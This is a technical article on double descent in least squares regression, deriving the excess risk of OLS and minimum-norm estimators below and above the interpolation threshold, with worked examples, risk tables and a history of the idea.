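# Double descent and the excess risk of near-interpolating and over-parameterised least squares estimators

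## Least squares, excess risk and the interpolation threshold

Double descent is a pattern in how a model's error on new data changes as the number of parameters grows. The error first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Neural networks, random forests and linear regression all show this pattern, and for linear regression most of the curve can be derived by hand. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, still calls a complete theory of double descent elusive, but includes linear regression among the models for which a rigorous account exists.

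The second fall surprised many people because statistics courses routinely teach the bias–variance trade-off. A model with too few parameters misses real structure (bias), and one with too many fits the noise in its sample (variance), so the best size lies in between. On that view, a model with zero training error already has too many parameters, and adding more should only make its predictions worse.

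### The model and its errors

The data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Each xᵢ is a vector of p features, an independent random draw from a distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The response is

yᵢ = xᵢ·β + εᵢ

where β is a fixed, unknown vector of p coefficients and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ² and does not depend on xᵢ. Stacking the feature vectors as rows gives an n × p matrix X, and stacking the responses gives a vector y. The ratio p/n is γ, and a model with γ above 1 is over-parameterised. The squared length of β is r², and r²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio.

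A candidate coefficient vector b has training error |y − Xb|²/n. On a fresh pair (x₀, y₀) its expected squared error is

σ² + (b − β)'Σ(b − β).

Even predicting with the true β incurs an error of σ², the irreducible noise. The remaining error is the excess risk. If the features are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated with unit variance so that Σ is the identity matrix, the excess risk is the squared distance between b and β. Always predicting zero then has excess risk r², called the null risk. An estimator should easily do better than this, but near the peak it often does not.

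Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the vector b with the smallest training error. When p is at most n and the columns of X are linearly independent, the only such vector is (X'X)⁻¹X'y. Its training error is normally positive when p is below n and drops to zero at p = n, where there are as many unknowns as equations. This point is called the interpolation threshold, a name that *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) traces to comparing the number of parameters with the number of samples.

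An interpolator is a predictor with zero training error. A near-interpolator has a positive training error below σ², so it fits the sample more closely than the true β does on average. The ratio of training error to σ², written τ, is 0 for an interpolator and between 0 and 1 for a near-interpolator.

### Many exact fits and the shortest one

Past the threshold, the best fit is no longer unique. For example, if a model has two parameters and the only sample is x = (3, 4) with y = 10, every b on the line 3b₁ + 4b₂ = 10 fits exactly. The vectors (2, 1), (0, 2.5) and (−2, 4) all have zero training error, but at a new point x₀ = (1, 0) they predict 2, 0 and −2.

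Adding any multiple of (4, −3) moves the fit along that line without changing its predictions on the training data. Such directions make up the null space of X. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that the exact fits generally form a flat space of dimension p − n, so each added parameter adds a dimension. Some rule has to select one of these fits, and the excess risk depends on which rule is used.

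The minimum-norm estimator β̂ is the shortest vector that minimises training error. In the example it is (1.2, 1.6), with length 2. Every other exact fit equals (1.2, 1.6) + t(4, −3) for some nonzero t and has squared length 4 + 25t². The estimator arises in three ways.

The minimum-norm estimator is X⁺y, or equivalently (X'X)⁺X'y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. The matrix X stretches vectors along perpendicular directions vₖ by factors sₖ, its singular values. The pseudoinverse undoes this stretching by dividing by sₖ where sₖ is positive, and returns zero along the remaining directions. In the example, the only nonzero singular value is 5, and the formula gives (3, 4)·10/25. When the columns of X are linearly independent, X⁺y is the OLS estimator, so the same formula applies on both sides of the threshold.

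The minimum-norm least squares estimator is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero, so it is also called ridgeless least squares. Ridge regression minimises |y − Xb|²/n + λ|b|², which has one solution for any λ > 0 and any p. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) writes this solution in terms of the singular values sₖ of X. With the penalty scaled as here, ridge regression replaces the factor 1/sₖ in the least squares solution with sₖ/(sₖ² + nλ), which tends to 1/sₖ as λ goes to zero. In the example, the ridge solution is (30, 40)/(25 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows and tends to (1.2, 1.6) as λ goes to zero.

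Gradient descent converges to β̂ if it starts at b = 0 and repeats the update b ← b + tX'(y − Xb), with a step size t no larger than one over the largest eigenvalue of X'X. Hastie and colleagues give the short proof. Each update adds a combination of the rows of X, so the iterates stay in the space those rows span, and the only minimiser of the training error in that space is the shortest one. In the example, t = 0.02 gives (0.6, 0.8), then (0.9, 1.2), with each update halving the remaining error. Starting elsewhere can lead to a different minimiser. From (0.8, −0.6), the same procedure converges to (2, 1), because no update can change the component along (4, −3).

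Gradient descent, a standard training algorithm, reaches the minimum-norm estimator without any explicit constraint to keep the coefficients small, so the estimator is more than a mathematical convenience. However, its predictions depend on the units of the features. If the second feature is recorded in units half as large, so that x = (3, 8), the minimum-norm prediction at (1, 0) falls from 1.2 to about 0.41. OLS predictions below the threshold do not depend on units, and they stay the same if the features are whitened, that is, transformed linearly so that their covariance becomes the identity. Beyond the threshold, whitening generally changes the predictor.

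### Bias and variance for a given feature matrix

Write Σ̂ = X'X/n for the sample covariance and Π = I − Σ̂⁺Σ̂ for the projection onto the null space of X. Substituting y = Xβ + ε into the pseudoinverse formula gives

β̂ − β = −Πβ + (X'X)⁺X'ε.

The error has a part that does not involve the noise and a part that is linear in it. Average the excess risk over the noise while holding X fixed. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, and the covariance of the noise part is σ²(X'X)⁺, or (σ²/n)Σ̂⁺. What remains is

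E[excess risk | X] = β'ΠΣΠβ + (σ²/n)·Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ),

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Hastie and colleagues record this as a standard lemma, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, proves it line by line. The risk formulas for the minimum-norm estimator on both sides of the threshold come from evaluating these two terms.

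The bias term measures the part of β that lies in the null space of X. Suppose the true β in the example is (2, 1), the features are isotropic and there is no noise. The response is 10 and the estimator returns (1.2, 1.6), which differs from β by (0.8, −0.6), a vector of squared length 1. The estimator recovers 4 of the total signal r² = 5 and loses 1, since the single sample gives no information about the lost direction. When p is at most n and X has full rank, the null space contains only the zero vector, so the bias is zero. This assumes the true relation is linear in the chosen features. McKelvey treats the case where it is not, in which a bias remains on both sides of the threshold.

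If noise changes the response from 10 to 10 + ε, the estimate moves by ε(3, 4)/25, so with isotropic features the variance is σ²/25. If the sample were x = (0.3, 0.4) instead, the null space and the bias would be the same, but the noise would move the estimate by ε(0.3, 0.4)/0.25 and the variance would be 4σ², a hundred times larger. When the sample varies little along some direction, fitting the noise requires a large coefficient, which causes a large error at a new point that varies by a normal amount along that direction.

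For isotropic features, the variance term is σ²/n times the sum of 1/λₖ over the nonzero eigenvalues λₖ of Σ̂, where λₖ = sₖ²/n. Tiny positive eigenvalues therefore make the variance large. An eigenvalue of exactly zero adds no variance, because the pseudoinverse sets the estimate to zero in that direction, which contributes to the bias instead.

McKelvey uses this to locate the peak. Adding a feature adds a column to X. By the classical interlacing theorem for singular values, a new column cannot raise the smallest singular value while p is below n, and cannot lower it once p has reached n. The inverse square of this value, which is the largest factor by which the fit amplifies noise, is therefore greatest at p = n. By the same inequalities, when the features are isotropic, each new column increases the sum of 1/sₖ² before the threshold and cannot increase it afterwards. For these features,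 the variance is therefore highest at p = n for any X of full rank, not just on average.

How large the sum gets depends on the features. McKelvey also constructs features whose columns are orthogonal and of equal length up to p = n. All singular values are then equal, none approaches zero, and the sum grows only in proportion to p. A square or nearly square random matrix, by contrast, tends to have nearly linearly dependent columns, and so a smallest singular value close to zero.

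The one-sample example also shows a second descent. With the feature 3 alone, p = n = 1 and the variance is σ²/9. Adding the feature 4 reduces it to σ²/25. Hastie and colleagues give a similar explanation for the drop, which is that when the fit can be spread over more columns, the smallest norm that achieves an exact fit generally decreases.

### One sample, many samples, and where the test points lie

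The decomposition averages over the noise but not over X, so it gives the risk conditional on one set of training features. The realised excess risk for a single dataset still varies around this conditional value because its noise is also a single draw. Averaging over X as well gives the expected risk, which is a property of the procedure rather than of any dataset. Near the threshold, the expected risk may be infinite even though the conditional risk is finite for every full-rank X.

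A separate matter is where the predictor faces its test. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, distinguish three settings:

- Fixed-X: the training features are not random, and the test uses new responses at those same points.
- Same-X: the training features are random and the error averages over them, but the test points are still the training points.
- Random-X: the test point x₀ is a fresh draw from the feature distribution.

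Excess risk as defined above is a Random-X quantity, and the large peak depends on that choice. If the test points are the training points instead, Σ̂ replaces Σ in the variance term. The trace Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ̂) counts the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂, so each contributes σ²/n regardless of its size, and the total never exceeds σ². A huge coefficient along a poorly sampled direction adds little error if the test points also vary little along it. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, for least squares with linearly independent columns, the Random-X error is never below the Same-X error, whatever the feature distribution or the shape of the true function. They also describe Fixed-X as arguably the predominant view of regression in statistics, which may be one reason so few textbooks mention the peak.

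### The curve and its history

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*. Their risk curve joins the textbook U, with its "sweet spot" below the interpolation threshold, to a second descent beyond the threshold. They found this shape in random-feature regression, two-layer neural networks and random forests, and reported that the second descent typically reached a lower risk than the sweet spot. In linear regression, whether it does so depends on the features and the signal. They attributed the second descent to larger families of functions containing smoother exact fits, which learning methods can find by favouring small norms.

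They presented the pattern as previously unknown. They suggested that earlier researchers might have missed it because classical statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features, and because people who used richer families almost always added regularisation, which flattens the peak.

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter to the journal that had published the paper, that nobody had overlooked double descent. They cite a 1989 experiment by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, who trained classifiers on artificial data using minimum-norm linear regression. The experiment varied the number of samples and kept the number of parameters fixed, but the peak sits in the same place because its position depends on the ratio of the two. The physicists who took up the subject plotted error against n/p, the inverse of γ. In a second 1989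 paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier tied the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which is close to the modern explanation.

Loog and colleagues credit Opper and co-authors with a first theoretical result in 1990. It showed that when the number of parameters p goes to infinity at a fixed ratio to the number of samples n, now known as the proportional limit, the pseudoinverse solution improves as soon as p moves away from n in either direction. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin showed that adding purely random features to a classifier at p = n could improve it, and in 2000 Duin published curves on real data, plotted against the number of features, that look much like those of 2019. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) also rejects the idea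 that double descent is a modern discovery and dates it at least to a 1989 paper by Opper and co-authors.

The critics are right on the narrow question of priority, because the peak and second descent in minimum-norm linear regression were published three decades before they were named. Loog and colleagues themselves grant that the evidence from neural networks and random forests went significantly further. They also point to a result in Duin's older experiments that bears on the cause of the peak. The linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin between classes instead of minimising squared error, improved steadily with no peak.

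## Expected risk with fewer parameters than samples

For OLS with Gaussian features, the excess risk has an exact average over training samples. If p is at most n − 2, it is

E[excess risk] = σ²p/(n − p − 1),

and at p = n − 1 and p = n it is infinite. The formula is much older than the name double descent. Rosset and Tibshirani trace close relatives of it to Stein in 1960 and Tukey in 1967. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, worked it out while looking for the number of features that minimises prediction error. It is still in everyday use: *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) has it as the first lemma on least squares, with a proof of three sentences.

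### Deriving the Gaussian formula

When p is at most n, a Gaussian feature matrix X has full rank with probability one. The bias is then zero, and the excess risk averaged over the noise is just the variance term, σ²·Tr((X'X)⁻¹Σ). It remains to average over X. Loureiro (2025), in *Random design analysis of ridge regression*, starts by whitening the features. A Gaussian feature vector with covariance Σ has the same distribution as Σ^{1/2}z, where z has p independent standard normal entries. Stacking n such vectors gives X = ZΣ^{1/2}, so X'X = Σ^{1/2}Z'ZΣ^{1/2}. Inside the trace the factors of Σ cancel:

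Tr((X'X)⁻¹Σ) = Tr((Z'Z)⁻¹).

Z'Z is a Wishart matrix with n degrees of freedom, and its inverse is an inverse Wishart matrix. For p ≤ n − 2, the mean of the inverse is I/(n − p − 1), where I is the p × p identity matrix. The trace of this mean is p/(n − p − 1), and the formula follows.

Geometry explains both the n − p − 1 and the infinite values in the mean of an inverse Wishart matrix. Each column of Z is a vector of n independent standard normal numbers. Subtracting its projection onto the other p − 1 columns leaves a remainder in a space of n − p + 1 dimensions, and the corresponding diagonal entry of (Z'Z)⁻¹ is one over the squared length of that remainder. Because a standard normal vector has no preferred direction, this squared length is a chi-square variable with k = n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of its reciprocal is 1/(k − 2), or 1/(n − p − 1), when k > 2, and infinite otherwise.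 When the mean is finite, adding up the p diagonal entries gives p/(n − p − 1).

This works only if k is at least 3. Near zero, the chi-square density behaves like u^{k/2 − 1}, so the average of 1/u involves the integral of u^{k/2 − 2}, which diverges at zero when k is 1 or 2. In those cases, p = n and p = n − 1, very short remainders are common enough to make the average infinite. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, noticed a technical problem in an earlier proof of the infinite cases and gave another proof that leads to the same values.

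OLS estimates the coefficient of a feature from its remainder, the part of that feature orthogonal to the other features. The variance of the estimate is σ² divided by the squared length of the remainder. Each additional feature removes one dimension from the space in which the remainder can lie. With 100 samples and 98 features, only three dimensions are left.

### What β and Σ do to the risk

The expected risk does not depend on the true coefficients β, because the bias is zero, or on the feature covariance Σ, because whitening the features does not change OLS predictions. Strong correlation between features, a common worry in applied regression, therefore has no effect on the expected prediction error.

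Correlation between features does make the coefficients harder to estimate. Mourtada (2020), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the expected squared distance between the Gaussian-feature OLS estimate and β as σ²·Tr(Σ⁻¹)/(n − p − 1). For two features with unit variance and correlation 0.9, Tr(Σ⁻¹) is about 10.5, compared with 2 for uncorrelated features. The expected squared error of the coefficients is therefore more than five times as large, while the predictions are just as accurate. The errors in the two coefficients mostly have opposite signs, so they largely cancel when predicting at new points whose features have the same correlation.

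### Fixed features and the training error

If the test points are the training points, the excess risk of OLS is σ²p/n, whatever the features are. For Gaussian features, the expected excess risk at new points is larger by a factor of n/(n − p − 1). This factor is close to 1 when p is small compared with n, so σ²p/n is a good approximation in textbook problems with a handful of features and hundreds of samples.

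The two settings differ in what one more parameter costs. With fixed features, every parameter adds σ²/n. With Gaussian features, going from p to p + 1 parameters adds

σ²(n − 1)/((n − p − 1)(n − p − 2)).

For n = 100, this is about 0.013σ² at p = 10 and 1.4σ² at p = 90. The hundredfold difference arises entirely because, with more features in the model, each feature has less variation that the others don't explain, and its coefficient can only be estimated from that variation.

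The expected training error is σ²(1 − p/n), which falls linearly as p grows. So τ is on average 1 − p/n, and OLS below the threshold is normally a near-interpolator. At n = 100 and p = 90, the training error averages 0.1σ², while the expected squared error on new data, including the irreducible noise, is 11σ², or 110 times as large.

Because this factor depends only on n and p, it can be used to correct the training error. Multiplying the training error by n(n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1)) gives an unbiased estimate of the error on new data when the features are Gaussian and the true relation is linear. Rosset and Tibshirani point out that this is the same as the Sp criterion, which Tukey proposed in 1967. Breiman and Freedman found that using Sp to choose how many variables to enter is asymptotically optimal as the number of available variables grows. The correction is noisy when p is large,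 because σ² has to be estimated from the residuals. Rosset and Tibshirani calculate that at p = n/2 the variance of the estimated prediction error is roughly 16 times what it would be if σ² were known.

### Features left out of the model

The expression σ²p/(n − p − 1) increases from the first parameter onwards, so it contains the rise to the peak but no first descent. The first descent appears when the model omits features that matter. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, consider D independent standard Gaussian features, of which the model uses only p. Write s² for the sum of the squared coefficients of the omitted features. These features are independent of the included ones, so to the fitted model they are simply more noise, with variance s². The expected excess risk for p ≤ n − 2 is

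s² + (σ² + s²)·p/(n − p − 1).

The first term is the signal that the model cannot express, and the second is the earlier formula with a larger noise variance. Adding a feature lowers s² but leaves fewer residual degrees of freedom. Comparing the expression at p and p + 1 shows that a new feature lowers the expected risk exactly when its squared coefficient exceeds (σ² + s²)/(n − p − 1), where s² is the omitted signal before the feature enters. This threshold rises steeply as p approaches n.

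One example in the paper has n = 40, D = 100, r² = 1, σ² = 1/25 and squared coefficients proportional to 1/j² for the j-th feature. If the features enter in order of importance, the expected excess risk starts at 1 with no features, falls to about 0.08 at p = 14, and climbs to about 1.9 at p = 38. This is the U-shaped curve shown in textbooks. It requires knowing the right order in advance, and Belkin and his co-authors call such a selection "prescient". If the features enter in random order instead, and D is greater than n + 1, the expected risk rises from the first feature onward, because the signal an average feature captures lowers the risk by less than estimating its coefficient raises it. The best model with fewer parameters than samples therefore has no features.

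Breiman and Freedman concluded that the optimal number of regressors, p, is a small fraction of the number of data points, n. This conclusion holds as long as p stays below n.

### From Gaussian features to any features

Real features are rarely Gaussian. Polynomial terms, categories and the outputs of a neural network layer are not, and without Gaussian features the mean of (X'X)⁻¹ usually has no closed form. Mourtada studies the minimax excess risk, which is the lowest worst-case expected excess risk that any estimator can achieve. The worst case is taken over all vectors β of p numbers, with the feature distribution and the noise variance fixed.

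Write Σ̃ = Σ^{−1/2}Σ̂Σ^{−1/2} for the sample covariance of the whitened features. If n is at least p and X has full rank with probability one, Mourtada proves that

minimax excess risk = (σ²/n)·E[Tr(Σ̃⁻¹)],

and that OLS attains it. This holds for every such feature distribution and every σ².

The right-hand side is the variance term of OLS averaged over X. OLS has this risk for every β, so its worst-case risk is no higher, which proves half of the result. For the other half, Mourtada draws β from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/(λn) in each coordinate, and takes the noise to be Gaussian. Ridge regression with penalty λ has the lowest average risk for this β, namely (σ²/n)·E[Tr((Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ)]. No estimator can have a worst-case risk below this average. As λ goes to zero, the variance of β grows without bound and the average rises to the risk of OLS.

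Even a statistician who knows the exact feature distribution or noise variance therefore cannot improve on the worst-case risk of OLS. However, this result depends on β being unrestricted. If β is known to have a small norm, ridge regression can do better, as the proof illustrates.

### Risk as leverage

Mourtada then rewrites the risk in terms of leverage, a standard regression diagnostic. Add a fresh point x₀ to the n training points and refit. If the response at x₀ changes by one unit, the fitted value at x₀ changes by

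ℓ = x₀'(X'X + x₀x₀')⁻¹x₀,

which is the leverage of x₀. It lies between 0 and 1. A leverage close to 1 means that the fit at x₀ follows the response there almost exactly, because the other points contain little information about it.

To connect leverage with risk, set S = X'X and q = x₀'S⁻¹x₀. The variance of the OLS prediction at x₀ is σ²q. Averaged over x₀, q equals Tr(S⁻¹Σ), so the expected excess risk is σ²·E[q]. The Sherman–Morrison formula describes how an inverse changes when a matrix gains a term of the form x₀x₀':

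(S + x₀x₀')⁻¹ = S⁻¹ − S⁻¹x₀x₀'S⁻¹/(1 + q).

Multiplying by x₀' on the left and x₀ on the right gives

ℓ = q − q²/(1 + q) = q/(1 + q).

Solving for q gives q = ℓ/(1 − ℓ), and therefore

E[excess risk] = σ²·E[ℓ/(1 − ℓ)].

A test point with leverage 0.5 contributes σ² to this average, and one with leverage 0.99 contributes 99σ².

The average leverage does not depend on the feature distribution. The leverages of the n + 1 points add up to the trace of (S + x₀x₀')⁻¹(S + x₀x₀'), which is the p × p identity matrix, so their sum is always p. All n + 1 points come from the same distribution and none is special, so each has mean leverage p/(n + 1). The function ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is convex, and by Jensen's inequality its mean is at least its value at the mean leverage. Substituting p/(n + 1) for ℓ gives

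E[excess risk] ≥ σ²p/(n − p + 1).

This bound holds for OLS with any feature distribution that gives X full rank. By the minimax theorem, it also applies to the worst case of any other estimator. The bound has no unknown constants, and Mourtada contrasts it with earlier lower bounds from information theory, which have the right order p/n but often lose a constant factor. Feature design cannot remove the rise in risk towards the interpolation threshold, at least for an unregularised fit with noisy responses.

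### Why Gaussian features are nearly the easiest

The bound and the exact Gaussian value differ only in their denominators, by 2. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, they compare as follows.

| Parameters p | Fixed features, p/n | Lower bound for any features, p/(n − p + 1) | Gaussian features, p/(n − p − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 8.18 | 10 |
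| 98 | 0.98 | 32.7 | 98 |

Up to p = 50, no feature distribution can have an expected risk more than about 4% below the Gaussian risk. In the proportional limit, the bound and the Gaussian risk both tend to σ²γ/(1 − γ). The bound is much less informative close to the threshold. It is 49.5 at p = 99 and 100 at p = 100, while the Gaussian risk is infinite at both. Holzmüller, who extended the bound to the over-parameterised side, remarks that the bound presumably does not capture the full height of the peak.

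The size of the gap depends on how much leverage varies from point to point, since Jensen's inequality holds with equality when leverage is constant. For example, if a single feature takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, every point has leverage 1/(n + 1) and the risk equals the bound, σ²/n. For a single Gaussian feature, the risk is σ²/(n − 2).

With many Gaussian features, the leverage ℓ is nearly constant too. Mourtada explains that a whitened Gaussian vector has a uniformly random direction and a length very close to √p, so no direction is poorly covered and few points are unusually long or short. The leverage follows a beta distribution with parameters p/2 and (n + 1 − p)/2. At n = 100 and p = 50, its mean is 0.495 and its standard deviation is 0.07, which is too small to matter much. At p = 98 with the same n, 1 − ℓ has a mean of only 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.024.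 Some points therefore have 1 − ℓ very close to zero, and these points make the Gaussian risk three times the bound.

Features spread uniformly over a sphere have exactly constant length, and Holzmüller conjectures that they give the lowest noise-induced error. The conjecture has been proved for p = 1 and for n = 1. In an experiment with 30 features, neural networks trained to produce features that minimise this error gave results consistent with it. The possible improvement over Gaussian features is small except near the threshold.

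Some feature distributions, however, give a much higher risk than the Gaussian. In a simulation with n = 100 and p = 50, Rosset and Tibshirani generated strongly correlated features in blocks, with normal, uniform or heavy-tailed distributions (a t distribution with four degrees of freedom). Over 5,000 repetitions, the Gaussian formula was extremely accurate for the normal features and very accurate for the uniform ones, but the variance for the heavy-tailed features was well above the formula. This is consistent with the leverage identity, because a few very long feature vectors have high leverage and largely determine the fit.

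With isotropic Gaussian features, OLS beats the null risk on average only if p is below (n − 1)·SNR/(1 + SNR). For n = 100, that means at most 49 parameters with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and at most 82 with a ratio of 5. Between that limit and the interpolation threshold, setting every coefficient to zero gives a lower expected risk than OLS.

### Degenerate features

The minimax theorem requires X to have full rank with probability one. This fails when the feature vector has a positive probability of lying in some fixed hyperplane through the origin. Mourtada calls such distributions degenerate and proves that their minimax excess risk is infinite for every n.

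An example with a single feature shows why. The feature is 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise √2 or −√2 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. With n = 10, all ten values are zero with probability 1/1,024. The responses are then pure noise and carry no information about β. The minimum-norm estimator returns 0 and has excess risk β². Its expected risk is therefore at least β²/1,024, which grows without bound as β grows. For general n, the probability that all values are zero is 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks with more data but is never zero.

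The minimax risk is infinite here because it takes the worst case over β. For any given β, the expected risk of the minimum-norm estimator in this example is finite. At n = 100 the chance of drawing only zeros is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so that event matters only if a coefficient is enormous. This is reassuring, because degenerate features are common. In a regression with an intercept, one yes/no feature is enough to cause the problem, since every sampled person might answer "no". The infinite minimax risk is an obstacle to theorems that hold uniformly over β, but a practitioner with a few balanced categories and plenty of data can ignore it.

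The expected risk can also be infinite when a distribution puts too much probability near a hyperplane, even if it puts none on the hyperplane itself. For example, suppose a single feature lies between −1 and 1, and its absolute value is below t with probability t^{1/50}. The feature is almost surely nonzero, so OLS is almost surely well defined. But values very close to zero are so common that, even with one parameter, the expected risk is infinite for every β until n exceeds 100. Mourtada's upper bounds on the risk assume a limit on how much probability can lie near any hyperplane.

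Mourtada's infinite-risk result also covers every case with p greater than n. In these cases, the training samples always leave β undetermined in some directions, and no estimator can keep its expected risk bounded over all β. A finite risk formula past the interpolation threshold must therefore depend on the size of β.

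## Expected risk with more parameters than samples

For isotropic Gaussian features and p at least n + 2, the minimum-norm estimator has

E[excess risk] = r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1).

Here r²(1 − n/p) is the bias and σ²n/(p − n − 1) is the variance. With any noise, the expected risk is infinite at p = n and p = n + 1. Belkin and colleagues derive the formula as part of a more general result in their paper on weak features.

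### Deriving the bias and the variance

With isotropic features, the bias for a given X is |Πβ|², the squared length of the part of β in the null space of X. Let P = I − Π be the projection onto the row space, the n-dimensional space that the samples span. By Pythagoras, |Πβ|² = r² − |Pβ|².

Rotation doesn't change the distribution of a standard Gaussian vector, so it doesn't change the distribution of the row space either. The expected squared length of Pu is therefore the same for every unit vector u. Over p perpendicular unit vectors, these squared lengths add up to the trace of P, which is n, so each has mean n/p. On average, the projection therefore keeps r²n/p of the signal's squared length and loses r²(1 − n/p).

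The variance for a given X is σ²·Tr((X'X)⁺). The matrices X'X and XX' have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the variance also equals σ²·Tr((XX')⁻¹). XX' is an n × n Wishart matrix with p degrees of freedom, so the calculation from below the threshold applies with n and p exchanged. The mean of the inverse is I/(p − n − 1), whose trace is n/(p − n − 1).

The same geometry also applies here, with samples in place of features. The variance now depends on how much of each sample's feature vector is orthogonal to the other n − 1 samples. That remainder lies in p − n + 1 dimensions, which is only two at p = n + 1, so the expected variance is infinite there. With 100 samples, the variance is almost the same at half the threshold (1.02σ² at p = 50) as at twice the threshold (1.01σ² at p = 200).

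The bias is still r²(1 − n/p) without Gaussian features if we average over a β of random direction, as Lee and Lee (2024) do in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*. For any X of rank n, the average of |Πβ|² is then r²/p times the trace of Π, and that trace is p − n.

Lee and Lee also drop the assumption of independent noise. If the noise has covariance matrix Ω, then for isotropic Gaussian features the expected variance is Tr(Ω)/(p − n − 1), because the mean of (XX')⁻¹ is a multiple of the identity. Only the average noise variance matters, so correlations between the errors have no effect. They prove a version of this for every feature matrix whose distribution is unchanged when an orthogonal matrix mixes the samples, and simulations with autocorrelated and clustered errors agree with it. This is useful for economic data, where errors are rarely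 independent.

### Why bias grows while variance shrinks

Suppose n = 100, p = 200, r² = 4 and σ² = 1. The bias is 2 and the variance is 100/99 ≈ 1.01, so the expected excess risk is about 3.01. This is about a quarter below the null risk of 4.

Suppose that the whole signal is a single coefficient of 2. The minimum-norm fit without noise is Pβ, and its average is (n/p)β, so the estimated coefficient is about 1. To reproduce the responses exactly, the fit also puts small coefficients on the other 199 features, which have no real effect. The squares of these coefficients add up to about 1. The squared error in the true coefficient is also about 1, which brings the bias to 2.

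Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, call this spreading of the signal "bleeding". As p grows, the signal is spread over more features, and the estimate of each true coefficient shrinks further. In the limit of infinitely many features, the estimator recovers none of the signal, and the bias equals the null risk.

The noise spreads out in the same way, but this reduces the error it causes. When p is much larger than n, the sample vectors are nearly perpendicular and each has squared length close to p. Fitting an error εᵢ at sample i therefore adds only about εᵢxᵢ/p to the coefficients, a vector with squared length about εᵢ²/p. Over n samples, these squared lengths add up to about σ²n/p. Closer to the threshold, the sample vectors overlap more, so fitting one error without changing the fit at the other samples takes larger changes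 to the coefficients.

With n = 100, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the two terms change as follows.

| Parameters p | Bias | Variance | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.08 | 100 | 100.08 |
| 110 | 0.36 | 11.11 | 11.47 |
| 150 | 1.33 | 2.04 | 3.37 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 3.01 |
| 300 | 2.67 | 0.50 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 3.71 |

The risk falls below the null risk at p = 135, reaches its minimum at p = 202 and then rises back towards 4. With a weaker signal, there may be no such minimum. Without noise, the risk is zero up to p = n and rises steadily from there, so there is no peak or second descent.

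The table holds r² at 4 for every p, and the model always includes every relevant feature. Each row is therefore a different prediction problem, with the same amount of signal spread over a different number of features. So the table doesn't show what happens when a statistician adds features to a model of one fixed data source. That comparison requires a model that can leave out relevant features.

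### Fitting only some of the relevant features

The weak-features model of Belkin and colleagues, in which the statistician fits only p of D independent Gaussian features, does this. As before, s² is the signal in the omitted features, so the included ones carry r² − s². On both sides of the threshold, the expected excess risk is

- s² + (σ² + s²)·p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2,
- infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1, if σ² + s² is positive,
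- s² + (r² − s²)(1 − n/p) + (σ² + s²)·n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

The paper's formulas are larger by σ² because they include the irreducible noise. Above the threshold, as below it, omitted signal adds to the risk both directly and by acting as extra noise.

Suppose the statistician picks the p features at random. The omitted signal then averages r²(1 − p/D), and past the threshold the expected excess risk simplifies to

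r²(1 − n/D) + (σ² + r²(1 − p/D))·n/(p − n − 1).

The term r²(1 − n/D) doesn't depend on p. A larger model omits less signal but recovers a smaller share of the signal it includes, and for randomly chosen features these effects cancel exactly. The rest of the expected risk comes from fitting noise. It falls as p grows because less signal is omitted and left to act as noise, and because the fit spreads the noise over more coefficients. The expected risk therefore decreases from the peak to p = D.

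This happens even if the responses contain no noise. The table below uses n = 40, D = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0. It compares choosing features at random with adding them in order of importance, where the squared coefficient of the j-th feature is proportional to 1/j².

| Parameters p | Random choice | In order of importance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 0.07 |
| 22 | 1.79 | 0.05 |
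| 38 | 24.2 | 0.38 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite | infinite |
| 45 | 6.10 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 1.44 | 0.34 |
| 80 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When the features are chosen at random, the risk never falls below 1 before the peak. Past the peak, it drops below 1 at p = 71 and reaches 0.60 with all 100 features. The best model is therefore the largest one, which has two and a half times as many parameters as samples. The largest model is still the best with some noise. Belkin and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 here. They plot the same case with σ² = 1/25, for which the expected excess risk at p = 100 is 0.63.

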